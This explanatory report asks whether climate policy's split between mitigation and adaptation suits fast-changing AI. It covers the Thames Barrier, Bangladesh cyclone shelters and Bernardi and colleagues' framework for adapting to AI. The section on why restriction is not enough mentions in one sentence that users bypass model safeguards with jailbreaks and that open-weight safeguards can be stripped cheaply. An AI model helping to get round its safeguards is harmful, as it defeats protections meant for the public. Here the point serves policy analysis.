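# Mitigation and adaptation in climate policy, and whether the pairing works for fast-changing AI

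## The two halves of climate policy and the proposal to copy them for AI

Climate policy has two halves, mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation reduces the cause of the harm, mainly by cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Adaptation changes society so that a given amount of warming does less harm. For example, a city raises its flood defences, or farmers switch to crops that need less water. Since about 2024, several authors have proposed a similar division for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies would restrict or shape the most dangerous abilities of AI systems, and society would prepare for the abilities that spread anyway. The difficulty is that AI changes from one month to the next, while many effects of climate change arrive with decades of notice.

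### Mitigation, adaptation and the loss that remains

The usual definitions come from the *Annex I Glossary* in the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The glossary defines mitigation as human intervention that reduces greenhouse gas emissions or enhances "sinks", which remove those gases from the air, as a growing forest does. It defines adaptation as adjustment to the actual or expected climate, to limit harm or exploit benefits. The word "expected" means that a society can adapt before the climate changes, if someone can predict the change.

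Even when mitigation and adaptation have done all they can, some harm always remains, which can be called residual loss. The IPCC uses "residual risk" for the risk that remains after both, and "losses and damages" for the harm itself, whether or not it can be given a monetary value. According to a summary from the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, even effective adaptation leaves some loss well before society reaches a limit to adaptation, the point beyond which no available measure prevents intolerable harm. The losses are concentrated among the poorest, according to the same summary.

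John Holdren, an environmental scientist who later advised President Obama, used a blunter word, "suffering", for what is left over. "We basically have three choices: mitigation, adaptation and suffering," he said in January 2007, in a remark that Viewpoint Vancouver's *The Daily Alarm* (2007) reprinted. He said that society would do some of each, that the mix was still open, and that more mitigation would mean less need for adaptation and less suffering. In November, the Harvard Gazette (2007) reported him making the same remark at Harvard and predicting more of all three. Nobody has to choose suffering, which happens by default wherever mitigation and adaptation fall short.

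### Why climate policy needs both

Holdren (2007) set out the reasoning in *Meeting the Climate-Change Challenge*, slides for a United Nations commission that May. He argued that mitigation alone fails because it was already too late to avoid substantial change, and that adaptation alone fails because most protective measures cost more and work less well as the change grows.

The first claim has become firmer since. The world had warmed by about 1.1°C when the IPCC finished its latest synthesis. According to Carbon Brief, a climate news site, the synthesis projected about 3.2°C by 2100 under the policies in place at the end of 2021. Emissions also cannot stop overnight. Holdren said in another United Nations talk that if the energy system of 2050 has to look very different, the push to change it has to start decades earlier. People therefore have to live with some further warming whatever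 governments now decide.

The second claim is that each further increase in climate change costs more to adapt to than the last. A town can add half a metre to a sea wall fairly cheaply, but adding three metres may mean new foundations, and at some height it makes more sense to move the town. Each tonne of emissions avoided therefore reduces the harm and helps keep the rest within the range where adaptation is affordable. Sigma Xi's *Confronting Climate Change* (2007), by the expert group behind Holdren's slides, describes mitigation as keeping climate change manageable and adaptation as managing what proves unavoidable.

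In economists' simplest models, mitigation and adaptation are substitutes, as *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy investment, explains in its review of the field. Cheaper adaptation lowers the benefit of the next cut in emissions, because a town behind a good sea wall gains less from each centimetre of sea-level rise avoided. This leads to the worry about "adaptation moral hazard", that a society confident it can cope with warming will stop trying to prevent it. A wall can substitute for a small cut in emissions, but societies still need both, because without mitigation the warming can exceed any capacity to adapt.

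Adaptation can also backfire. *Is An Ounce of Mitigation Worth a Pound of Adaptation?*, an essay on a climate blog, cites evidence that levees along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh draw more people onto the floodplain, so a breach would kill more of them. The blogger concludes that society needs both mitigation and adaptation, but that mitigation needs more advocates because its benefits arrive late and are spread across the world, while a flood defence soon protects the people who pay for it.

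### How the comparison reached AI policy

Frontier models and open-weight models both matter for the comparison. A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Its developer usually keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, so it can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it, and a small team can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

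People worried about AI first borrowed the word "adaptation" from climate policy informally, in online discussions. They argued that even if developers built very powerful AI safely and with good intentions, there would be a difficult period before its benefits reached everyone. This period would be hardest in countries that were far from the developers and had no say in what they built. Participants assumed such AI would arrive, as climate planners assume some warming, and asked what institutions would need to be ready.

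*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, May 2024) drew the parallel more fully in its first footnote. The footnote compares climate mitigation, which tackles the risk at its source, with capability-modifying interventions, which affect what AI capabilities are built or who gets them. Adaptation takes those capabilities and their spread as fixed and reduces the resulting harm. The footnote also cites an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of total climate finance. Bernardi and colleagues thought the effort on advanced AI leaned heavily towards controlling capabilities, and they wanted more of it to go to adaptation.

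Bernardi and colleagues' main argument has the same structure as Holdren's case against mitigation alone, with falling training costs in place of accumulated carbon. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability therefore has to cover more and smaller actors every year, perhaps eventually including private individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues considered both impractical and undesirable. A rule that covers only the most advanced models stays feasible for longer, but it doesn't stop the spread of capabilities that used to be at the frontier.

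Safeguards can also fail, as when Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company had offered it to researchers on request. Restrictions are also imprecise. A model that refuses all questions about virology may hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists working on vaccines. This problem has only a weak parallel in climate policy, where hardly anyone wants the carbon dioxide for its own sake.

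Bernardi and colleagues say less about the other half of Holdren's case, that adaptation alone would fail, but they expect AI to be harder to adapt to than climate change. The technology moves fast, its effects could be very large, and the path from an AI system to a harm is often indirect. Problems may arrive faster than society can put solutions in place, and some of the damage may be permanent. One of the co-authors later retold the argument for general readers in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, using flood defences and new crops as the climate examples and again identifying the pace of AI's spread as the difficulty.

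Others have since taken up the comparison or built on the paper. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) draws on it to propose a way to measure resilience, meaning a society's capacity to adapt and to withstand and recover from harm. Legal scholars of risk regulation have also taken up the subject, including Wiener and Rowell in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025), whose subtitle refers to lessons from climate change policy. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (September 2026) gives a reason for adaptation that does not depend on falling costs, which is that people react to rules by getting round them or organising against them. It recommends that regulators who can expect such reactions plan for coping as well as for prevention.

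In a 2026 essay in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, a scholar of energy transitions called AI "climate change on steroids". The essay builds on the economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument that a small and poorly understood chance of climate catastrophe is enough to justify strong policy. The scholar argues that AI fits the same pattern, with a risk that is global, possibly irreversible and possibly existential. But the gravest climate risks lie decades or centuries ahead, while some AI experts describe catastrophes within the next several years.

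The author admits to not knowing how likely the scenarios are, and takes the timing from other people's forecasts. The possible catastrophes range from mass unemployment to engineered pathogens and disrupted power grids, and there is no reason they should all arrive on the same schedule. For the catastrophic risks, the author wants guardrails from Congress, which is mitigation. For lost jobs, the author wants adaptation through wage insurance, retraining and perhaps a public wealth fund funded by a tax on AI.

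The author infers from the short horizon that work must begin immediately. But if a harm is three years away and the protection against it takes five years to build, starting immediately will not be enough.

Restriction could be easier for AI than it ever was for carbon, at least for now, because fewer actors are involved. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay that a climate professional published in the summer of 2026, points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while advanced AI has a handful of frontier laboratories and perhaps a dozen or two states that matter. Bernardi and colleagues think restriction is getting harder, and both claims can be true, because few organisations can build the best model of a given year but many more can build its equal a few years later. The same essay says that climate advocates long treated adaptation as surrender, and it warns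 people in AI safety against repeating the mistake.

### Lead time and response time

All these authors agree that speed is the problem, but a claim about speed needs two quantities to compare. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) comes close to supplying them with its "adaptation-speed problem", in which AI systems can enter a workplace faster than the organisation can revise how it arranges and governs the work. The following test makes the comparison explicit. It was devised for this report and is not an established measure in either field.

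Lead time is the time between a credible warning of a harm and the arrival of that harm. Response time is the time needed to decide on, fund, build and put in place a protective measure. Society can complete the measure before the harm arrives only if

lead time ≥ response time.

Suppose a laboratory demonstrates in January that its newest model can imitate anyone's voice from a five-second recording. Banks that recognise customers by voice over the phone now have a credible warning. Ten months later, somebody releases an open-weight model with the same ability and thieves begin to use it, so the lead time is ten months. One bank needs two months to decide on a different security check, three to find the money, six to build the system and three to move its customers across, so its response time is fourteen months. The bank is therefore exposed for four months, and whatever thieves take in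 that period is residual loss.

The bank could close the gap by working faster or by having a replacement ready. Delaying the open-weight release by four months would also close it. Such a delay is a capability-modifying intervention, so restriction can allow more time for adaptation, just as slower warming gives a town more time to build a sea wall.

Both sides of the inequality involve difficulties. A warning gives people time to respond only if those who would have to act find it credible, and the IPCC's definition of an early warning system accordingly includes the capacity to communicate as well as to forecast. On the response side, deciding to act may take longer than building what is needed. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, and the Resources essay complains that the US government has never adopted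 the carbon prices and stronger safety nets that researchers worked out years ago.

The test does not apply to no-regret measures, which are worth their cost whichever forecast turns out to be right and so can start before anyone knows what is coming. Holdren observed that saving water, strengthening public health and reinforcing buildings would all be worthwhile even if the climate did not change.

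Passing the test does not guarantee safety, since a measure can be finished on time and work badly. Failing it does not always mean disaster either. Cars killed growing numbers of people for much of the twentieth century before road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept rising. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all contributed. By the standard of the inequality, that adaptation came far too late, and people died in the meantime. But because crashes happen one at a time, society could learn from each one and prevent later deaths, which it could not do after a harm that came all at once or could not be undone.

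Whether AI leaves enough lead time to adapt therefore has to be tested separately for each harm, by estimating both the lead time and the time adaptation would take. Fraud that a bank can stop with a new security check may pass the test easily, even if a pandemic that requires new vaccines fails it.

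## How climate adaptation gets its lead time, and how well the time is used

Climate planners get most of their lead time because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly to warming. The deep ocean takes centuries to millennia to warm, and ice sheets melt over similarly long periods, so the sea will keep rising long after the emissions that cause it. Engineers can be confident that London's high tides will be higher in 2070 than they are now, though nobody knows exactly how much higher.

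Turning that knowledge into a finished defence takes several steps. Scientists turn global projections into local ones, because engineers need to know how high a storm tide will reach at a particular quay, which also depends on whether the land there is sinking or rising. Planners compare the measures that could cope with that height, then someone finds the money and contractors build. Afterwards, the responsible authority keeps monitoring the sea and the condition of its walls, and revises the plan when the readings differ from the projections. Response time runs from the choice of measure to the end of construction. Monitoring and revision increase lead time by giving earlier warning that the next measure is due.

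### London from the 1953 flood to the Thames Barrier

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm drove the North Sea over the defences of eastern England and killed more than 300 people. The disaster prompted a full review of London's flood defences, according to AP-PLAT, an information platform on climate adaptation. The following year, a government committee recommended a barrier across the Thames. Ministers, port authorities and shipowners then argued for more than a decade over where to put it and how wide to make the openings, because large ships still sailed to docks upstream. The mathematician Hermann Bondi reviewed the proposal for the government in 1967 and also recommended a barrier. Parliament authorised it in 1972, and construction began in 1974.

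The Thames Barrier is a row of ten steel gates across 520 metres of river near Woolwich, which operators raise when they expect a dangerous tide. The engineering institution IET dates its operation from 1982, while the local news site Greenwich Wire (2026) gives 1984, the year of the official opening. Parliament took nineteen years after the 1953 flood to authorise the Barrier, and engineers took about ten more to get it working. London avoided another such flood in those years, partly because engineers raised the river walls as a stopgap and partly by luck.

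### Pathways and trigger values

The designers of the Thames Barrier expected it to last until 2030. To plan beyond that date, the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, had to allow for a possible sea level rise this century of anywhere from a few tens of centimetres to more than a metre. Building for the highest estimate straight away could waste billions of pounds, but London could be left exposed if the agency built for a middling one.

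Adaptation pathways are a way round this problem. Planners draw up a sequence of measures and adopt each one only when an indicator, such as sea level, crosses a set value. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* and applied it to the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. For each measure, they ask what conditions would make it fail. If a wall can cope with at most half a metre of sea-level rise, half a metre is its "adaptation tipping point", and the year the sea reaches that level is its "sell-by date". The tipping point is the same however fast the sea rises, but the sell-by date could be 2090 if the rise is slow and 2050 if it is fast.

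Haasnoot and colleagues draw the measures as lines on a kind of underground map. Each line ends at its measure's tipping point, with stations along the way where planners can change to another line. Some routes are dead ends. For example, a city may find it cheapest to raise its walls for now, but if developers meanwhile build flats on the only site for a larger barrier, the city can't switch to the barrier later. Planners therefore look for early measures that keep later ones possible. They also choose what to monitor and set trigger values at which work on the next measure begins.

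The trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because building takes time. In simplified form, if the present defence fails when the indicator reaches X, the indicator rises at a steady rate r, and the next measure has a response time of T, then work must begin when the indicator reaches

X − rT.

If the indicator moves fast enough, this value falls below today's reading, which means that work should already have begun.

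The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012, applies the method to London. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the plan's thresholds. The agency and its partners have to finish raising the walls downstream of the Thames Barrier before the water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year exceeds 5.24 metres at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. An improved or new Barrier has to be ready before the equivalent level at the Barrier exceeds 6.5 metres. The walls upstream have to be higher before the gates close more than 50 times a year on average, because the operators would then no longer have enough time for maintenance. Higher walls would let the gates stay open on more tides.

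Under the current plan, set out in the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, officials must choose the Barrier's successor by 2040 and have it working by 2070, thirty years later. The agency's monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), found that the sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. If extreme water levels rise at the same rate, they gain about 11 centimetres in thirty years, so officials must choose when the extreme level at the Barrier is about 6.39 metres, 11 centimetres below the threshold. In the highest official projection, however, the sea rises by 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, or more than 10 millimetres a year on average. At that rate, they must choose when the level is about 6.19 metres, 20 centimetres lower.

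### How London's dates have moved

The agency converts its thresholds into calendar deadlines and moves the deadlines as evidence comes in. Staff check the estuary every five years and revise the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The required wall heights stay the same and only the dates change, just as a tipping point stays fixed while a sell-by date moves. The agency completed its first full revision in 2023.

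| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the Barrier's successor | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the successor working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The 2021 review had already suggested that work upstream would be needed earlier. Sea-level rise at Southend had accelerated markedly, averaging 1.4 millimetres a year from 1911 to 2018 but 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. The agency adopted the highest official projection and found that ordinary spring tides, the highest regular tides, were starting from a higher level than it had assumed. Better measurement had the opposite effect downstream, because it showed that the baseline for extreme storm tides was lower than the 2012 plan had assumed.

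The deadline for choosing a successor to the Thames Barrier moved ten years earlier, although the date by which it must be working did not change. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency wanted enough time for planning and approval before construction. It also raised its allowance for planning the downstream walls from five years to between ten and fifteen. A good part of the revision therefore corrected the estimate of how long a response takes and had little to do with sea level.

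One of the indicators, the number of Barrier closures each year, has been hard to interpret. Operators closed the Barrier 24 times in the year to mid-2001, 20 times in the year to mid-2003 and 50 times in the very wet year to mid-2014, but five times or fewer in most years. The 2021 review found no statistically significant increase. An authority that waited for a clear trend in these figures would lose years of lead time, so the agency relies on projections of future closures as well as the record of past ones.

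In August 2026 Greenwich Wire, citing the Financial Times, reported that senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The agency's published date is still 2070. The officials' reason was wear, because operators have used the gates more than expected. RIA Novosti (2026), relaying the same story, adds that heavy use has interfered with repairs and that 50 closures a year are expected by 2035. If that figure is an average, closures will reach the threshold for higher walls upstream fifteen years before the 2050 deadline for raising them.

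If a successor needs thirty years, one that has to work by 2050 needed a decision in 2020, and one for 2060 needs a decision in 2030. But thirty years is an allowance, and a determined government could probably build one faster, since the Barrier itself opened twelve years after Parliament authorised it. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke instead counts 31 years from the flood to the opening, and criticises the agency's "wait-and-see attitude". The agency says in its defence that it will reassess every option by 2030 and already plans for the higher sea-level scenario. Both have a point. Waiting for better readings saves money only if the authority can then act quickly, and London's record on that is mixed.

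Keeping options open also costs money. Nobody has chosen a site for a new barrier, so the Environment Agency needs rights to land for all the options, and land in the estuary is scarce. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, roughly 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and partly because defences are deteriorating faster than expected. The officials who spoke to the Financial Times expect a replacement Barrier alone to cost at least £20 billion, according to IET. The agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's roughly 3,000 fixed defences, so other owners have to do much of the work. In London, the agency can use an 1879 law to make them maintain their defences.

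The plan also does not protect everyone equally. The agency intends to keep most defences at their present height along the outer estuary's marshes, where there are few buildings, and to accept more frequent floods there.

### How little of the notice gets used

London is rich, has more than a century of tide records and began planning early. Much of the world has had the same decades of warning about climate change and has built far less. Decades of notice make adaptation possible, but they do not ensure that anyone pays for it or builds it. A comparison with AI therefore cannot assume that people use the time to prepare just because climate change comes on slowly.

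Money is the best-documented shortage. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published the 2026 edition of its annual *Adaptation Gap Report*, *Ready? Not*, in November. UNEP estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). International public finance for adaptation was between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, about a tenth of the estimated need. It grew by only $1 billion between 2023 and 2024, allAfrica (2026) reports. At the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, governments called for tripling adaptation finance by 2035, but UNEP calculates that even this would cover only 20 to 29% of the need after inflation.

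These figures leave out what developing countries spend from their own budgets, so they do not show that nine-tenths of the work is going undone. But the $305 billion also excludes the private sector's own needs, which could double it. The Mail & Guardian, reporting on the 2025 edition, notes that 58% of adaptation finance in 2022 and 2023 was debt, so a country may have to borrow to protect itself and borrow again after the next disaster. Adaptation finance from one developing country to another rose from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges increase in adaptation financing as climate risks intensify* (2026).

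Governments have been much better at planning. According to a summary of UNEP's findings by IISD, a research institute, 172 of 197 countries had a national adaptation plan, strategy or policy by 2025, and only four had not started on one. Thirty-six countries had plans that were out of date.

The IPCC reached a similar judgement in its Sixth Assessment in 2022, finding that most adaptation so far was small in scale, incremental and confined to one sector at a time, with more planning than implementation. Incremental adaptation adjusts an existing way of life, as when a farmer irrigates more, without changing it fundamentally, as when a village moves inland. The IPCC also found that adaptation was unequal. Between 2010 and 2020, the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was fifteen times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones.

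Evidence that adaptation works is thinner than the amount of activity suggests. *A systematic global stocktake of evidence on human adaptation to climate change* (Berrang-Ford et al., 2021) reviewed 1,682 studies of what people had done to adapt. It found mostly local, piecemeal changes in behaviour and almost no evidence about whether these had reduced risk, so the number of adaptation projects is not proof of success. The changes may have worked, but few researchers had measured the results, and it is hard to show that a flood would have been worse without a particular ditch.

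### Cyclone deaths in Bangladesh

Bangladesh, a poor country, provides the clearest measured success of adaptation. In November 1970, before the country's independence, a cyclone there killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people. A warning had gone out, and the meteorologists Neil Frank and S. A. Husain estimated in 1971 that about 90% of people in the area knew a storm was coming, but only about 1% took refuge in a strong building. There were few such buildings, and many people had no reason to believe this storm would be worse than others.

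Within a few years, the government and the Red Crescent set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which trains volunteers to carry warnings from house to house and help people get to safety. Governments and donors built raised concrete shelters along the coast, many of which also serve as schools. But progress was slow, and in 1991, more than twenty years after the first disaster, another cyclone killed about 140,000 people. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern et al., 1993), based on interviews with survivors, found that nearly 22% of people who did not reach a brick or concrete building had died, while everyone who did reach one had survived.

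That finding was a strong argument for building more shelters. The next great storm was Cyclone Sidr in 2007, and around three million people left their homes before it hit. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, put the toll at 4,234, less than a hundredth of their figure of 500,000 for 1970. They attribute the decline to warnings, shelters, evacuation plans, embankments and replanted coastal forest. Cyclone Amphan killed fewer than thirty people in Bangladesh in 2020.

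Differences between the storms explain part of the fall. Sidr came ashore at low tide and partly over the Sundarbans, a large mangrove forest that weakened its surge. But those differences can hardly explain a hundredfold drop, and Myanmar's experience the following year suggests how much preparation matters. Indian forecasters warned the Myanmar government about Cyclone Nargis roughly two days ahead, but the country had no comparable system of volunteers and shelters, and about 138,000 people died or disappeared.

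Each of these storms gave only a few days' warning, which is too little time to build a shelter but enough to walk to one that already exists. Over decades, Bangladesh had in effect cut its response time from years to hours. It could do so because cyclones keep hitting the same coast in much the same form, so the country knew what to build and could learn from each failure, though those failures killed a great many people.

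### Heatwaves that outran the plans

Gradual warming can still cause sudden harm. Average temperatures rise by a fraction of a degree per decade, but heat deaths are concentrated in particular weeks. In late June 2021, the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, breaking Canada's previous record of 45°C. A wildfire destroyed most of the village the next day. The province's coroners attributed 619 deaths to the heat and found that 98% of the victims had died indoors.

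Scientists had warned for decades that heatwaves would get worse, but not that a temperate region would exceed its records by such a margin. Even preparing for the worst heat on record would not have been enough. Forecasters saw the heat coming several days ahead, too late for the province to fit cooling in thousands of homes. World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists who study the causes of extreme weather, estimated that even in the present climate such heat would come to the region only about once in a thousand years.

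A country's options after such a shock depend partly on how much the remedy costs. A heatwave in August 2003 killed about 15,000 people in France, many of them old and living alone. By the next summer the government had a national plan, with a warning system, cool rooms in care homes and registers of isolated people for officials to check on. Fouillet and colleagues (2008) estimated that, on the pattern of earlier years, the heatwave of July 2006 would have caused about 6,450 extra deaths, but they counted about 2,065. They could not separate the plan's effect from that of greater public awareness, but either would count as adaptation, and it took three years. But the gains have limits. Ballester and colleagues (2023) estimated that heat killed more than 61,000 people across Europe in the summer of 2022, after nearly two decades of such plans.

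### Measures that backfired

Some adaptation leaves people worse off, which researchers call maladaptation. The levees on the Jamuna, for example, drew more people onto the floodplain. In Fiji, several villages built seawalls to keep out the waves. *Dam(n) Seawalls* (Piggott-McKellar et al., 2020) describes how the walls trapped water on the landward side and flooded the villages.

Eriksen and colleagues (2021) reviewed adaptation projects in developing countries and found that some had reinforced people's vulnerability, moved it onto others or created new kinds. For example, an irrigation scheme that gives water to landowners may take it from herders downstream. Often the cause was that planners had a poor grasp of why people were vulnerable and had left the poorest out of the decisions. More notice would not have helped much in such cases, because the planners were not short of time.

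The longest-running example is in Bangladesh and involves some of the same embankments that helped reduce cyclone deaths. From the 1960s, engineers enclosed large areas of the south-western delta to keep salt water off the fields. This protected the crops but also shut out the silt that the tides used to deposit, so the land sank. *Flood risk of natural and embanked landscapes on the Ganges–Brahmaputra tidal delta plain* (Auerbach et al., 2015) reports that the enclosed land had lost between 1 and 1.5 metres of height, while the mangrove forest next to it, which had no embankments, had stayed fairly level. After Cyclone Aila broke through the embankments in 2009, the tides flooded some of this land for about two years and left silt that raised it by tens of centimetres.

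## What counts as adapting to AI

Climate planners can agree that a sea wall, a cyclone shelter or a heatwave plan is adaptation, but it is less obvious which measures count as adapting to AI. Bernardi and colleagues take capabilities and their spread as given, so for them adaptation includes making a dangerous model less useful to criminals who already have it, but not keeping the model away from criminals.

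### The chain from development to impact

In their framework, harm from AI arises in five stages. Someone develops a capability, which then diffuses as users get access to it. Someone uses it, either to do harm or in a way that risks an accident. The use causes an initial harm, such as a break-in to a computer system, which leads to a wider impact, such as deaths, financial losses or damage to national security. Lawyers similarly distinguish between a wrong, an injury and the resulting damage.

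The main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors an email to one person, often posing as a colleague, to get into a company's systems. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model that writes such emails well, and sells access to it. A criminal uses it to send thousands of these emails to staff at an arms manufacturer. An employee falls for one, and the criminal copies confidential files. He sells them to a foreign state, which reproduces a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and more people die as a result.

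Society can step in before each stage. Before development, the company can train its model to refuse such requests, or decide not to build the capability. Before diffusion, it can offer the model only over the internet and cut off customers who break its terms. These are all capability-modifying interventions.

The remaining three points are adaptation, and all of them assume that the criminal has the model:

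- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The arms manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can prosecute offenders. A prison sentence comes after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues still class it as avoidance because the threat of it deters other criminals.
- Defence accepts that the emails go out and makes them less likely to work. The company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
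- Remedy assumes that the criminal already has the files. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones. The government can also give the company's engineers less reason to go and work for the foreign state, which may struggle to use the designs without their know-how.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests that the remedy for an ordinary financial scam could be insurance or compensation for the victims. Good enough compensation could in principle leave no net harm.

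Bernardi and colleagues advise starting from a particular harm and working outwards, because several routes can lead to it. A disloyal employee could also copy the manufacturer's files. An email filter would not stop that employee, but a rule that two people must approve access might. Measures close to the harm tend to cover more routes, including ones nobody foresaw.

They apply the same scheme to election manipulation and to terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

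| | Election manipulation | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone fakes recordings of a candidate and targets them at particular voters | A terrorist group uses AI to find and exploit flaws in a power company's software |
| Initial harm | Voters believe false things about the candidates, or about when and where to vote | The power goes off, or equipment suffers lasting damage |
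| Impact | The result departs from what voters want, and trust in elections falls | Deaths, economic damage, a risk of international conflict |
| Avoidance | Criminalise interference; make social media users prove they are human | Cooperate across borders to trace and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Run awareness campaigns; record where pictures come from; detect fakes | Share information about attacks; find and patch flaws first |
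| Remedy | Investigate impartially and, in extreme cases, hold the vote again | Keep backup power in hospitals; rehearse restarting the grid |

Rerunning an election is drastic, but Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done it at least in part. Bernardi and colleagues would want robust evidence of manipulation first. They also describe the "liar's dividend", where a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people believe nobody can tell the difference. An awareness campaign that taught voters to distrust everything could make this worse, much as some sea walls in Fiji trapped the water they were meant to keep out. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to prompt ideas, without claiming that any particular measure works.

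### Resilience as the capacity to keep adapting

New capabilities keep appearing, so society has to go through the exercise repeatedly. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks.
2. Find and compare possible responses.
3. Put the best ones in place and measure whether they work.

They define resilience as society's capacity to carry out this cycle. By this definition, a country with excellent spam filters but nobody watching for new kinds of fraud has adapted to AI but is not resilient to it.

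Assessing a risk means working out how a particular system could cause harm. Some evidence is available before a model exists, for example if developers have to register large training runs, but it shows only roughly where new abilities may appear. Tests before release show more. Incident reports show what has gone wrong, but only after someone has been harmed, and AI's part in the harm is often hard to trace.

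Finding a response may mean inventing something, as engineers invented the airbag. Researchers also have to check what a measure costs and how much it hinders useful activity. Even a good measure can stall because few people understand the need for it, the responsible institutions lack money or skills, or countries fail to coordinate. In 2024, for instance, the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, lacked access to frontier models before their release. One reported reason was the difficulty of coordinating with similar institutes abroad.

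Bernardi and colleagues fear that AI will raise problems faster than society can get through these steps. Delay would then be especially dangerous where an early harm leads to a worse one. Their example is a major disruption to the labour market that causes mass discontent and political instability, which would be harder to deal with than the first job losses. Assessing the risk affects the lead time, because it determines when the warning comes, while choosing and installing a measure takes up the response time.

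The cycle also depends on repeated attempts. Bangladesh learned to protect people from cyclones over several decades and many disasters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) observes that efforts to make society resilient to AI benefit from repeated attempts but have few opportunities for them. It calls on companies and governments to treat today's smaller harms as practice for larger ones, which makes sense only to the extent that the later harms resemble the earlier ones.

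### Why restriction is not enough on its own

Bernardi and colleagues argue for adapting to AI as well as restricting it because training costs are falling, safeguards can fail, and restrictions can block good uses along with bad ones.

Safeguards can fail in several ways. Some developers leave them out on purpose. Mistral, a French company, has released some models without them so that users can test and refine their own. Users can also bypass a model's safeguards with cleverly worded requests, or jailbreaks, without having its weights. Thieves may steal weights that a developer meant to keep private. A government can require safeguards at home, but other governments may not.

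The argument about good uses is different because it would apply even if restrictions worked perfectly. If society can cope with misuse, it can restrict fewer good uses, and developers can release more models openly.

Adaptation could easily become an excuse for carelessness. Bernardi and colleagues foresaw that readers might read their paper as a call for less effort on restriction. They call restriction "crucially important" and say that successful adaptation should not give developers free rein to take risks. The same worry about moral hazard has existed in climate policy for years.

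### Resilience in practice by 2026

Resilience began as a proposal, but by 2026 it was a standard heading in international assessments. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 divided safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth area, on the grounds that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

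The fullest survey is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. The report defines resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. A company can resist a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login, absorb it by isolating infected machines, and recover by restoring files from offline backups. Adapting here means changing the system afterwards so that the next attack does less harm. Bernardi and colleagues use the term more broadly and would call nearly all of these measures adaptation.

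The judgement that current efforts are "uneven and largely untested" matters more than the difference in vocabulary. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little evidence that most measures work in an AI setting, and the report's own examples come from problems unrelated to AI. The evidence for climate adaptation is also thin, although climate researchers have had far longer to look for it.

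The sums for resilience that the *International AI Safety Report* lists are mostly small compared with private investment in generative AI, which came to $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The UK's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, Anthropic announced $10 million for research on AI's economic effects, and OpenAI committed $50 million to causes such as public understanding of AI. The exception is the OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience. The total for resilience depends almost entirely on how much of that pledge goes to it.

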